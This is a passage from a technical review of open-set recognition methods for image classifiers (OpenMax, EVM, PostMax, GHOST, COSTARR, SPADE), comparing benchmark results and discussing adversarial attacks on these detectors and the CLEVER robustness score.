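In 2022, Sagar Vaze and three colleagues compared dedicated open-set methods with ordinary classifiers that they had optimised for performance on the known classes. According to Bahavan and colleagues, the ordinary classifiers could match or exceed the dedicated methods because of their training procedure, without any component designed for unknown inputs. *COSTARR* similarly describes two leading tail methods, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM), as not much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. Terrance Boult, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop both methods, which makes this concession more credible, although the paper also promotes his newer method.

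### OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine on ImageNet

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* tested both methods on three sets of ImageNet classes. Each set includes *example unknowns*, which are images that are available during training and belong to classes the network should reject.

| Test | Known classes | Example unknowns | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | dogs | other four-legged animals | devices, vehicles, food and similar |
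| P2 | some hunting dogs | other hunting dogs | other four-legged animals |
| P3 | a mixture of categories | other classes from the same categories | further classes from the same categories |

The researchers used software from the laboratory that invented the two methods, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain poor results. However, their OpenMax measures cosine distances between deep features, while the 2016 version measures distances between logit vectors.

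The settings of OpenMax and the EVM were chosen by a search on validation data that included example unknowns. After ordinary training, the search gave OpenMax tail sizes of 750 to 1,000. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so a tail of 1,000 contains more than three quarters of the class. Extreme value theory no longer justifies fitting a Weibull to a tail that large, so the Weibull is only a flexible curve fitted to the distances.

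The search also multiplied the distances between training images and their class mean by 2.0 to 2.3 before fitting. The researchers suspect this was necessary because the network had already learned those images, so their features are distributed differently from those of new images. Fitting the tail to held-out images might remove the need for this correction.

The table shows the results for unknown classes after ordinary training. Its last two columns give the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly when it accepts 1% or 10% of unknown inputs. A dash means no threshold could lower the share of accepted unknown inputs to 1%, because too many of them had the highest possible score.

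| Test | Postprocessor | AUROC | Correct at 1% | Correct at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | MSP | 0.881 | 32% | 55% |
| P1 | MaxLogit | 0.969 | 50% | 66% |
| P1 | OpenMax | 0.920 | 55% | 62% |
| P1 | EVM | 0.916 | 31% | 59% |
| P2 | MSP | 0.773 | 19% | 44% |
| P2 | MaxLogit | 0.852 | 28% | 50% |
| P2 | OpenMax | 0.759 | 17% | 42% |
| P2 | EVM | 0.820 | 19% | 45% |
| P3 | MSP | 0.801 | – | 54% |
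| P3 | MaxLogit | 0.836 | 21% | 52% |
| P3 | OpenMax | 0.810 | – | 55% |
| P3 | EVM | 0.815 | 18% | 52% |

OpenMax helped most on P1, where the unknown inputs look nothing like dogs and the system has to be strict. MaxLogit came close there and needs no tuning. On P2, OpenMax did worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and on P3 no postprocessor was clearly better than the rest.

The researchers also trained networks with the Entropic Open-Set loss, which teaches a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an example of an unknown input. After this training, OpenMax had a lower AUROC than MSP on P1, 0.954 against 0.966, but at 1% false acceptance it classified 59% of known inputs correctly, against 41% for MSP. Comparing AUROC alone would therefore miss OpenMax's advantage at this rate. The settings search favoured this kind of result because it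 maximised the correct answers at four fixed rates of false acceptance.

The EVM got only 3% right in the same comparison. It uses the gaps between known classes to predict where unknown inputs will lie. The researchers doubt that settings tuned on four-legged animals carry over to vehicles and food. But the EVM also helped little on P3, where the example unknowns are similar to the unknown classes.

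Tests on familiar kinds of unknowns can greatly overstate how well a method works. On P3, Entropic Open-Set training raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.736 to 0.912 when the test used new images from the example-unknown classes. For classes that the network had never seen, the AUROC rose only from 0.801 to 0.834.

### Five training methods and five postprocessors

van den Bergh and colleagues returned to these three tests in 2026 and added two small ones. The small tests use four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, averaged over five random trials. The study crosses five postprocessors with five training methods:

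- ordinary training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers;
- ARPL, which learns for each class a point that stands for everything outside it;
- an extra output, trained to recognise the example unknowns as a class of their own;
- Outlier Exposure, which is nearly the same as Entropic Open-Set training;
- Objectosphere, which also shrinks the feature vectors of example unknowns directly.

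Manuel Günther had helped develop both GHOST and PostMax, but OpenMax received the most tuning. The researchers chose its tail size and other settings on validation data for every test and training method, while the other four algorithms needed no such search. They also divided PostMax's logits by the feature magnitude plus 1, because dividing by a magnitude below 1 would have inflated them.

After ordinary training, the AUOSCR values, in percent, were as follows:

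| Postprocessor | CIFAR, 10 unknown | CIFAR, 50 unknown | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.2 | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| MaxLogit | 94.4 | 92.5 | 76.8 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
| OpenMax | 92.9 | 91.2 | 76.5 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
| PostMax | 92.8 | 90.7 | 76.7 | 68.8 | 78.9 |
| GHOST | 93.0 | 90.0 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 78.8 |

OpenMax beat MSP by 0.7 to 1.4 points on four tests and lost by 0.2 points on P3. It never beat MaxLogit, which requires no fitting. On ImageNet, OpenMax's ability to change the predicted label lowered accuracy on known inputs by 0.3 or 0.4 points.

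On the small tests, only MaxLogit made much difference, adding about two points. Training with example unknowns had a larger effect on these tests, raising the AUOSCR of MSP by up to 5.9 points. On P3, none of the three training methods that use example unknowns improved on ordinary training with MSP.

The small tests were also a poor predictor of GHOST's performance on P1. At 1% false acceptance with ten unknown CIFAR classes, GHOST accepted and correctly labelled 28% of known inputs, compared with 64% for MSP. On P1, GHOST did best, with 71% compared with 53% for MSP.

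Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The CIFAR results varied by several tenths of a point, or even a full point, between trials, and the ImageNet results have no error ranges. The researchers repeated P2 with a different kind of network, a Swin-B transformer, and found broadly the same pattern.

The study also offers a rough check on the 2022 finding. It used the same three ImageNet tests and the same basic network, ResNet-50, as the 2024 evaluation, but changed the optimiser and other parts of the training.

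| Test | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2026 | AUROC of MSP, 2024 | AUROC of MSP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 68% | 77% | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| P2 | 68% | 74% | 0.773 | 0.801 |
| P3 | 78% | 86% | 0.801 | 0.864 |

On every test, the baseline improved more between the two studies than it did from adding OpenMax in 2024. The comparison is not controlled, but it is consistent with the view that an engineer should improve the classifier first.

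### Magnitude collapse

Outlier Exposure trains the network to assign equal probability to every known class when the input is an example unknown. If the final layer has no constant term, a feature vector of length zero produces exactly equal probabilities, because every logit is 0. The training therefore tends to shrink the feature vectors of example unknowns. Objectosphere explicitly penalizes the length of those vectors, and also penalizes known vectors that are too short.

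This works well when the example unknowns look different from the known classes. When they look alike, the known classes shrink along with the example unknowns, then overlap with one another and with real unknowns.

van den Bergh and colleagues looked for the damage by comparing classes. On P3, after training that shrinks magnitudes, differences in average feature magnitude explained up to 38% of the variation between classes in correct acceptance. They then reproduced the problem with handwriting. The digits were the known classes, the letters a to m were the example unknowns, and n to z were the unknown classes. A handwritten "l" or "i" can look just like a 1, and a "g" or "q" like a 9.

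The table gives the lowest and highest share of each digit that the system accepted and labelled correctly, across the five postprocessors.

| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1–97.6% | 89.5–91.9% | 86.7–97.9% |
| Extra output | 67.0–94.8% | 92.4–95.6% | 95.2–99.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 65.7–86.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7% | 93.6–95.3% | 97.7–99.6% |

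The damage to the digit 1 is clear. The results for the digit 9 are weak evidence of harm, because it did slightly worse than the other digits under Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere but better than it had under ordinary training.

The researchers recommend the extra output as a way to avoid the collapse. It rewards the network for being confident that an example unknown belongs to the extra class, and confidence needs long feature vectors. With $C$ outputs, the top probability is certain to exceed $1-\epsilon$ once the top logit leads the next one by more than

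$$\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \ln(C-1)$$

For 100 outputs and a probability of 0.99, the required lead is 9.2. If a feature vector of length 1 produces a lead of 2, it needs a length of 4.6 to produce a lead of 9.2.

The recommendation holds up fairly well on ImageNet but less well on the handwriting test, where some characters look identical and longer vectors cannot help a network tell them apart. With one postprocessor, the network with an extra output got only 67% of the 1s right, about the same as the worst result under Outlier Exposure.

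In the 2024 evaluation, the extra output ranked below Entropic Open-Set training. Example unknowns were given reduced weight in training the extra output but not in Entropic Open-Set training, which may explain part of the reversal. Even in that evaluation, the extra output had the higher AUROC on P3 when combined with MaxLogit, at 0.849 against 0.834.

### How much PostMax gains and loses

The gain of 8.3 points and the loss of 1.2 that van den Bergh and colleagues report for PostMax on P3 are hard to compare, because the gain is in operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) and the loss is in AUOSCR. Both are relative to MSP on the same network. The study's detailed results, which put the gain at 8.7 points, allow a like-for-like comparison:

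| Training on P3 | AUOSCR, MSP | AUOSCR, PostMax | OOSA, MSP | OOSA, PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| Extra output | 77.8 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Objectosphere | 78.1 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 71.4 |

Most of the large gain in OOSA makes up for an earlier loss. Adding the extra output had lowered OOSA with MSP from 78.2 to 70.7, and PostMax raised it to 79.4. That is only 0.3 points higher than PostMax achieved after ordinary training, which needs no example unknowns.

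The threshold probably caused that loss, since the AUOSCR of MSP barely changed. The researchers set the threshold on validation data containing the same classes of example unknowns that the network had trained on. The network gives those images very low scores, so a low threshold looks sufficient, but many unfamiliar images then score above it.

The cases where PostMax did worse than MSP fit the magnitude-collapse explanation. On the ImageNet tests, its AUOSCR was lower than MSP's only on P3, and only after the two kinds of training that shrink feature vectors. The researchers also tried multiplying the logit by the magnitude, which seems more sensible for such networks, but performance still suffered.

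### Rejecting unknowns and catching mistakes

None of these studies reports how well a monitor separates right answers from wrong ones on known inputs, but their AUROC and AUOSCR figures give indirect evidence. AUROC is the share of known-unknown pairs in which the known input scores higher. AUOSCR leaves out the pairs in which that known input is misclassified, so the difference between the two is the share of pairs in which a misclassified known input scores higher than the unknown one.

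After ordinary training on P3, in percent:

| Postprocessor | AUROC | AUOSCR | Pairs won by misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.4 | 78.1 | 8.3 |
| OpenMax | 86.4 | 77.9 | 8.5 |
| MaxLogit | 87.7 | 77.9 | 9.8 |
| PostMax | 88.7 | 78.9 | 9.8 |
| GHOST | 88.6 | 78.8 | 9.8 |

PostMax's AUROC was 2.3 points higher than MSP's, but 1.5 of those points came from giving higher scores to inputs with the wrong label. All of MaxLogit's improvement came from the same effect. On P2, PostMax gained 8.1 points, just over half of them from this effect.

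The network misclassified 14.3% of the known inputs on P3, which implies that a misclassified input outscored a random unknown in about 58% of pairs under MSP and 69% under PostMax. For correctly classified inputs, the figures were 91% and 92%. PostMax brought the scores of misclassified inputs closer to those of correctly classified ones, as expected of a method that measures only whether an input is familiar. An engineer who wants to detect misclassified known inputs has reason to keep MSP, or at least to measure this task separately.

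### GHOST and COSTARR

GHOST, the Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, records the mean $\mu_{c,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,d}$ of every deep feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images of class $c$. For a new input, it adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from the mean of the predicted class, and divides the top logit by the total:

$$s = \sum_d \frac{|\varphi_d - \mu_{c,d}|}{\sigma_{c,d}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{z_c}{s}$$

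Despite the name, the score never uses a Gaussian tail probability. It needs only the two summary numbers for each feature.

Take a class with weights of 3, 0.1 and 0, average features of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. GHOST notices an unknown input that is a faint copy of the class, which PostMax misses:

| Input | Features | Logit | PostMax ratio | Sum of deviations | GHOST score |
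|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known | 3.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 9.68 | 2.92 | 1.4 | 6.91 |
| Unknown, unusual features | 3, 4, 2 | 9.40 | 1.75 | 10.0 | 0.94 |
| Unknown, faint copy | 1.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.52 | 2.96 | 4.2 | 1.08 |

In the 2026 study, this advantage was small. After ordinary training, GHOST's AUOSCR was 0.4 points higher than PostMax's on P1, 0.3 points higher on P2 and 0.1 points lower on P3.

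COSTARR also compares the input with an average for its predicted class, but it first joins the feature vector $\varphi$ to a copy in which each feature is multiplied by the class's weight for it. The weighted copy shows what the classifier used for its decision, and $\varphi$ preserves what the weights suppressed. COSTARR then computes the cosine similarity between the joint vector and its average over the class's training images, rescales this similarity and the top logit to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two.

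*COSTARR* compares the method with its rivals on five networks pre-trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using four collections of unknown images. The OOSA on NINCO, the collection whose curators had removed stray ImageNet objects, was:

| Network | MSP | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
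| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR beat PostMax in all 20 combinations of network and collection, by 0.001 to 0.070. PostMax beat MSP in every combination except ResNet-50 on NINCO. The researchers set the thresholds with images from OpenImage-O. Three of them had also developed PostMax, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

The paper's claims of statistical significance are less convincing than this consistency. It reports p-values as low as 6 in $10^{17}$ from 15 paired runs, and attributes them to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With 15 pairs, that test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 6 in 100,000, so the figures must come from another calculation. The runs also reuse the same networks and many of the same images.

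The choice of threshold data can matter more than the choice of method. With thresholds set on 21K-P Hard, a collection whose classes closely resemble known ones, PostMax on ResNet-50 scored below MSP on all four test collections, by 0.058 to 0.175. PostMax still had the higher AUROC on three of the four, which means it ranked those images better than MSP, but its threshold transferred badly.

A study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that more than 40% of the content in the 21K-P collections overlaps with ImageNet's known classes. Some of the errors counted on these collections are therefore cases where a monitor correctly accepted an object from a known class. The overlap is 59.5% for Places and 20% for Textures.

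MaxLogit, the best postprocessor on CIFAR, did worse than MSP in 18 of the 20 combinations. The researchers also tested two methods from the top of the leaderboard for OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution detection. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal features, did worse than MSP in 19 combinations, and Nearest Neighbor Guidance did worse in all 20. These comparisons use OOSA, which also counts wrong labels and depends on a threshold chosen in advance, so a high place on the leaderboard does not guarantee good results in open-set recognition.

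### Does the extreme-value part do the work?

The tail model almost certainly does not explain PostMax's results, because its single fitted curve does not change the ranking. GHOST matches PostMax without a tail model, and COSTARR outperforms PostMax.

OpenMax is harder to judge because it fits a separate Weibull curve to each class, and these fits can change the ranking. A fair test would replace each Weibull with a Gaussian, or with a count of how many training images lie farther out, and change nothing else. None of the image studies described here ran this test.

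*COSTARR* comes fairly close to testing what the Weibull contributes. One reduced version of its method uses only the cosine similarity between an input's deep features and each class mean. The two large evaluations fitted OpenMax's Weibull to essentially the same quantity. The reduced version had a higher AUOSCR than MSP in all 12 comparisons, across three networks and four collections. On Hiera-H and NINCO it scored 0.809, against 0.760 for MSP and 0.784 for PostMax. Distance from a class mean is evidently informative without a tail model. However, the study did not run OpenMax on the same networks, so it does not show how adding the Weibull would have changed the results.

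The best evidence for modelling the tail is still the 2011 face-matching experiment on FERET, where the Weibull test beat T-norm. That test had a gallery of non-match scores for every probe, whereas a network's postprocessor has hundreds of training images per class and can do well with an average.

### Faces and other applications

Face identification is a natural application of meta-recognition because most people who pass a camera are not on the watch list. A threshold that works for checking one claimed identity can fail badly when the system searches a whole gallery. If a stranger has a 0.1% chance of matching each enrolled person, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching at least one person in a gallery of 602 is $1 - 0.999^{602}$, or about 45%.

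Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, built a test of this kind from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web. They enrolled 602 people with three photographs each. Another 1,070 people appeared in the training data but not in the gallery, like airport staff whom the cameras see every day. A further 4,096 were complete strangers. All the methods compared deep features from the same pre-trained face network:

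- A threshold on cosine similarity worked well when everyone was enrolled but poorly when some people were not.
- Linear discriminant analysis, which learns a projection that separates the training classes, was very good at rejecting the 1,070 familiar people but not the strangers.
- The EVM rejected both groups about equally well.

The comparison with linear discriminant analysis is the fairer of the two, because that method also learned from the 1,070 unenrolled people, whereas the cosine threshold did not. Two of the researchers had helped invent the EVM. The team also used the same photographs for training and enrolment, which they acknowledge biases the test.

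The EVM did well here but poorly on ImageNet, possibly because it uses the gaps between known classes to detect unknown inputs. That should work better when the unknowns are strangers' faces, which resemble the known faces, than when the known classes are dog breeds and the unknowns are vehicles and food. Differences between the features may also matter, since the face network had learned to tell apart people who were mostly not in the gallery.

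Outside these settings, the reported differences are smaller or absent. Henriksson and colleagues studied OpenMax as a safety monitor and found that it barely differed from the softmax baseline. COSTARR had a consistent lead on ImageNet, but not on text classification with BERT.

### The comparisons side by side

| Task | Method | Baseline | Result, method against baseline | Data used for tuning |
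|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject objects when the known classes are dogs (P1, 2024) | OpenMax | MSP | 55% against 32% correct at 1% false acceptance | example unknowns |
| Reject classes similar to known ones (P3, 2024) | EVM | MSP | AUROC 0.815 against 0.801 | example unknowns |
| Reject 50 unknown CIFAR classes (2026) | OpenMax | MSP | AUOSCR 91.2 against 90.4 | example unknowns |
| Reject other animals when the known classes are hunting dogs (P2, 2026) | OpenMax | MSP | AUOSCR 66.3 against 64.9 | example unknowns |
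| The same | PostMax | MSP | AUOSCR 68.8 against 64.9 | none |
| Reject NINCO images, ResNet-50 (2025) | PostMax | MSP | OOSA 0.623 against 0.675 | OpenImage-O, for the threshold |
| Reject NINCO images, Hiera-H (2025) | PostMax | MSP | OOSA 0.758 against 0.744 | OpenImage-O, for the threshold |
| Reject people who are not enrolled (2017) | EVM | cosine similarity | better on familiar people and on strangers | 1,070 unenrolled people, in training |
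| Catch wrong face matches (FERET, 2011) | Weibull test | threshold on the top score | equal error rate about 10% against 20% | tail size chosen on the test data |

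## Inputs built to deceive the classifier

The unknown inputs in those benchmarks were not designed to deceive the monitor. An attacker who wants to deceive it can start from two kinds of image. *Fooling images*, like those in the OpenMax experiment, are meaningless patterns that get a confident label. *Adversarial images* look like ordinary photographs of one class, but their pixels have been altered slightly to make the network predict another. They are almost identical to genuine photographs, so measuring distance in pixels cannot detect them. A monitor has to look for the difference inside the network.

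### Why fooling images stand out

Softmax itself encourages the mismatch between related classes that lets OpenMax catch many fooling images. The logarithm of the top class's probability $y_c$ changes with the activations $z$ at the rates

$$\frac{\partial \ln y_c}{\partial z_c} = 1 - y_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln y_c}{\partial z_k} = -y_k$$

Wolf images have average activations of 9 for wolf, 6 for husky and 1 for teapot, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. Raising the wolf activation increases the log of the wolf probability at a rate of 0.048, and lowering the husky activation increases it at almost the same rate, 0.047. Lowering the teapot activation has almost no effect. Anyone optimising an image for the wolf probability therefore has a strong incentive to suppress the husky activation, which is high in genuine pictures of wolves. Bendale and Boult found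 many regions of very low activation in the fooling images they plotted and suggest this as the explanation.

### Near and distant classes

In an example from Bendale and Boult, nearly invisible changes to an image of a hammerhead shark made the network classify it as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected this adversarial image. When the image was slightly blurred, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

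Sharks and divers are distant classes, which makes the attack easier to detect. Suppose the average activations are (6, 9, 1) for huskies and (1, 1, 9) for teapots. A wolf photograph altered just enough to become a "husky" might have activations of (7, 7.5, 1), only 1.8 from the husky average. A genuine wolf photograph can easily be that far from the wolf average. The same photograph altered to become a "teapot" might have activations of (6, 4, 6.5), which is 6.3 from the teapot average. Bendale and Boult say their method will fail if an attacker moves an image to a nearby class, such as from hammerhead to great white shark.

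In "Towards Open Set Deep Networks," Bendale and Boult ran no systematic test on adversarial images, because the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose. Random pairs would usually be far apart and make OpenMax look good, while the closest pairs would make it look bad. They argued that fooling OpenMax is hard because an image must score high for one class and keep the scores of the other 999 in proportion. They hoped that any image meeting both constraints would also look like the chosen class to a person.

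The fooling images in their experiment could not test that hope, because Nguyen and colleagues had designed them to deceive ordinary networks, not OpenMax.

### Softmax and OpenMax under attack

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked the same pre-trained network, GoogLeNet, with a softmax output and with OpenMax. They started from 12 images:

- eight photographs that both versions classified correctly;
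- two patterned fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues;
- two images of random noise.

OpenMax initially labelled the last four "unknown", whereas softmax labelled them coral reef, coil, velvet and window screen. The researchers tried to alter each image so that the system would give it each of the other labels the network can assign, which took about 12,000 attempts per experiment. An attempt succeeded if the system gave the altered image the intended label, regardless of the probability.

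They ran the attack in two versions. One aimed at the class scores, as attacks on ordinary networks do. The other aimed at the internal representation that OpenMax reads. The average success rates over the 12 images were as follows:

| Target of the attack | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| Representation that OpenMax reads | 98.3% | 98.3% |

OpenMax stopped about a fifth of the attacks on the class scores. The success rate of these attacks varied with the starting image, from 64.5% for a marmot to 91.0% for a wine bottle. OpenMax offered no measurable protection against attacks on the representation. A test that accounted for both success and image quality found no significant difference between softmax and OpenMax (p = 0.741).

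The successful images also did not look like the classes OpenMax assigned them. On a similarity scale designed to match human perception, where 1 means identical, the altered images averaged at least 0.988 against their originals for 11 of the 12 starting images, and about 0.95 for the other. Random noise still looked like random noise after OpenMax accepted it as a known object. This contradicts Bendale and Boult's hope that an image OpenMax accepted would also look right to a person.

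Rozsa and colleagues' experiment put OpenMax at a disadvantage by leaving out a step of the full method, which also rejects answers whose top probability is below a threshold. In one example, the system correctly recognised a stingray with a probability of 0.92, and after the attack it answered "goldfish" with a probability of 0.29. A strict threshold would have rejected the second answer, but it would also reject some genuine images, because Bendale and Boult's own system accepted correct answers with probabilities as low as 0.21. The attack also stopped as soon as the label changed, so continuing it might have raised the probability of "goldfish" above 0.29.

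The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only twelve images and one network. The main result is still persuasive, because one of the researchers had helped invent OpenMax and the advantage disappeared completely once the attack accounted for the monitor.

Later research has often skipped this kind of test. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) criticize standard benchmarks for concentrating on natural changes in the data and neglecting adversarial images. They separate attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector that guards it, and test 16 detectors against the first kind. They rate two as partially robust and none as fully robust. OpenMax was not one of the 16 tested. Attacks on the classifier alone are the easier test because the attacker isn't also trying to fool the detector.

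### A guarantee against small changes

A monitor that comes with a proof might end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. Atienza and colleagues offer one called SPADE (Sample-efficient Probabilistic Detection using Extreme Value Theory), which they tested on several kinds of image network. SPADE can abstain from answering but does not change the classifier.

SPADE first rescales every deep feature vector to length 1. For each training image, it measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest image of the same class, and it fits a GPD to the largest of these distances in each class. It accepts the classifier's label for a new input only if the input's distance to the images of that class is below a limit $a$, calculated from the fitted tail at confidence $1-\tau$. SPADE also fits a second set of models to the smallest distances between images of different classes, and uses them to calculate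 a separation $b$ that such pairs should exceed with the same confidence.

The proof also needs an assumption about the network. Changing the input by an amount $\varepsilon$ must move its feature vector by at most $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Suppose an attacker alters a training image of a wolf until the network calls it a husky. If SPADE accepts the answer, the altered image lies within $a$ of a husky in the training set. The original wolf lies at most $K\varepsilon$ from the altered image, so its distance from that husky is at most $K\varepsilon + a$. But wolves and huskies should be at least $b$ apart, so

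$$b \le K\varepsilon + a, \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{b-a}{K}$$

An attack that changes the image by less than this amount either fails to change the label or causes SPADE to abstain. With $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.8$ and $K = 10$, the attacker has to change the image by at least 0.05. With $K = 1{,}000$, the minimum is 0.0005, which offers hardly any protection. If $a$ exceeds $b$, as it could for two classes that overlap, there is no guarantee.

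Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that a very large $K$ makes the bound trivial. They therefore prove a second version with a separate constant for the neighbourhood of each training image, and report that their measurements of these local constants support using it in practice.

The geometric argument holds however the attacker chooses the alteration, so an attacker can't break it by knowing how SPADE works. But the guarantee may still fail with probability $\tau$. That probability is calculated for inputs drawn from the training distribution, whereas an attacker can search for inputs where the guarantee fails. If it failed for 5% of 50,000 possible starting images, the attacker would have 2,500 to choose from.

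The description of $b$ adds to the doubt. In the proof, the husky is one of those nearest to the altered image, so it is probably unusually close to the wolf too. Atienza and colleagues say they model the *minimum* distances between classes, which would allow for this, but their printed formula gives the distance between a random wolf and a random husky. That distance would usually be larger, which would make the guarantee too optimistic.

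Even a sound guarantee would cover only alterations of training images that are smaller than the bound. Larger changes can still be too small for a person to notice. Lorenz and colleagues give 8/255 of the brightness range as an example of a limit that keeps an image's meaning unchanged. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 values, so changing all of them by that much gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. SPADE's feature vectors have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart and $b-a$ cannot exceed 2. The guarantee could therefore cover such a change only if $K$ were no larger than about 1.15.

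Atienza and colleagues compared SPADE with five established detectors, including MSP and a plain nearest-neighbour distance, and reported that it is efficient relative to the state of the art. For adversarial images, the results of such comparisons depend on which attacks the researchers choose. For example, OpenMax looked safer than softmax until researchers attacked the representation it uses.

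### How far is the label from flipping?

SPADE's guarantee depends on knowing how quickly the network's features can change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already used extreme value theory to estimate how quickly the logits can change. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates how far someone would have to change a given input before its label flips, but does not try to detect attacks.

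Let $g(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $c$ over another class $j$. The label cannot change to $j$ until this lead falls to zero. If the lead is 4 and falls by at most 20 per unit of change in the input, the input must change by at least $4/20 = 0.2$. This maximum rate is the largest norm of the gradient of $g$ within a chosen distance $R$ of the input.

Nobody can check every point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the steepest of a sample of points will usually be less steep than the true maximum. If the sample reached only 16 in the example, the estimated safe distance would be 0.25 instead of 0.2. CLEVER therefore extrapolates:

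1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance $R$ of the input and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reversed Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint $\hat L$ as the steepest possible rate.
4. Divide the lead by this rate, and cap the result at $R$:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{\hat L},\ R\right)$$

The smallest score over all other classes $j$ describes how robust the prediction is against any change of label.

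Extreme value theory suits these data better than it suits a recogniser's scores, because each value is the maximum of a large sample of independently drawn points. The choice of a Weibull distribution is less secure. Weng and colleagues infer it from the gradient norms having an upper bound, but bounded data can also have a Gumbel limit or no extreme-value limit. Their appendix shows that for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the gradient norm can take only finitely many values. It therefore has a nonzero chance of equalling its maximum, which rules out any extreme-value limit. A large network may have so many possible values that the Weibull is still a good approximation.

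Across 11 networks, a goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the Weibull for 93.3% to 100% of the estimates. But the score uses only the fitted curve's endpoint, which lies beyond all the sampled maxima, and a curve can fit those maxima well and still have the wrong endpoint.

Attacks provide a more direct check. If an attack changes the label with an alteration smaller than the CLEVER score, the score was too high. Weng and colleagues compared the two on 100 ImageNet images for each of three networks, using a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner with randomly chosen target classes:

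| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average change the attack needed | Images with a score that was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

The figure for Inception-v3 rose to 25% when the attack targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. Weng and colleagues note that the attack's changes were only slightly smaller than the score in these cases. The percentages are minimums, because a better attack might show that more scores are too high.

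CLEVER is too slow to monitor inputs as they arrive. On the graphics card used in the study, each batch of 1,024 points took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, but even 50 would take more than seven minutes. A high score also shows only that the label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. A fooling image could score high if its top class had a large enough lead.

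### Misleading gradients

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of about 255 levels before the image reaches a fragile network. The network behaves much as before and is still easy to deceive, but its output now changes only when a pixel rounds to a different level. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every sampled point, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. *Gradient masking* refers to defences that make gradients useless without removing the underlying weakness.

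CLEVER does not strictly apply to a function with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If a classifier has a single input value and the ramps cover a millionth of its range, CLEVER's 512,000 sampled points will miss every ramp with a probability of about 0.60. Images have many pixels, so the ramps would have to be narrower still, but nothing prevents that. No tail model can solve this problem, because the sample contains no points from the steep regions.

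Goodfellow was more worried about unintended failures. When a unit in the network saturates, gradients can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes an input. CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and it samples many random points, so some are likely to fall outside small regions with misleading gradients. For a known rounding step, the designer can calculate the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original.

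They tested this correction on 100 ImageNet images with a DenseNet, adding either coarse colour rounding or JPEG compression. Neither addition should make the network much more robust, so an accurate score should not rise noticeably.

| Target class | No added step | Coarse rounding | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

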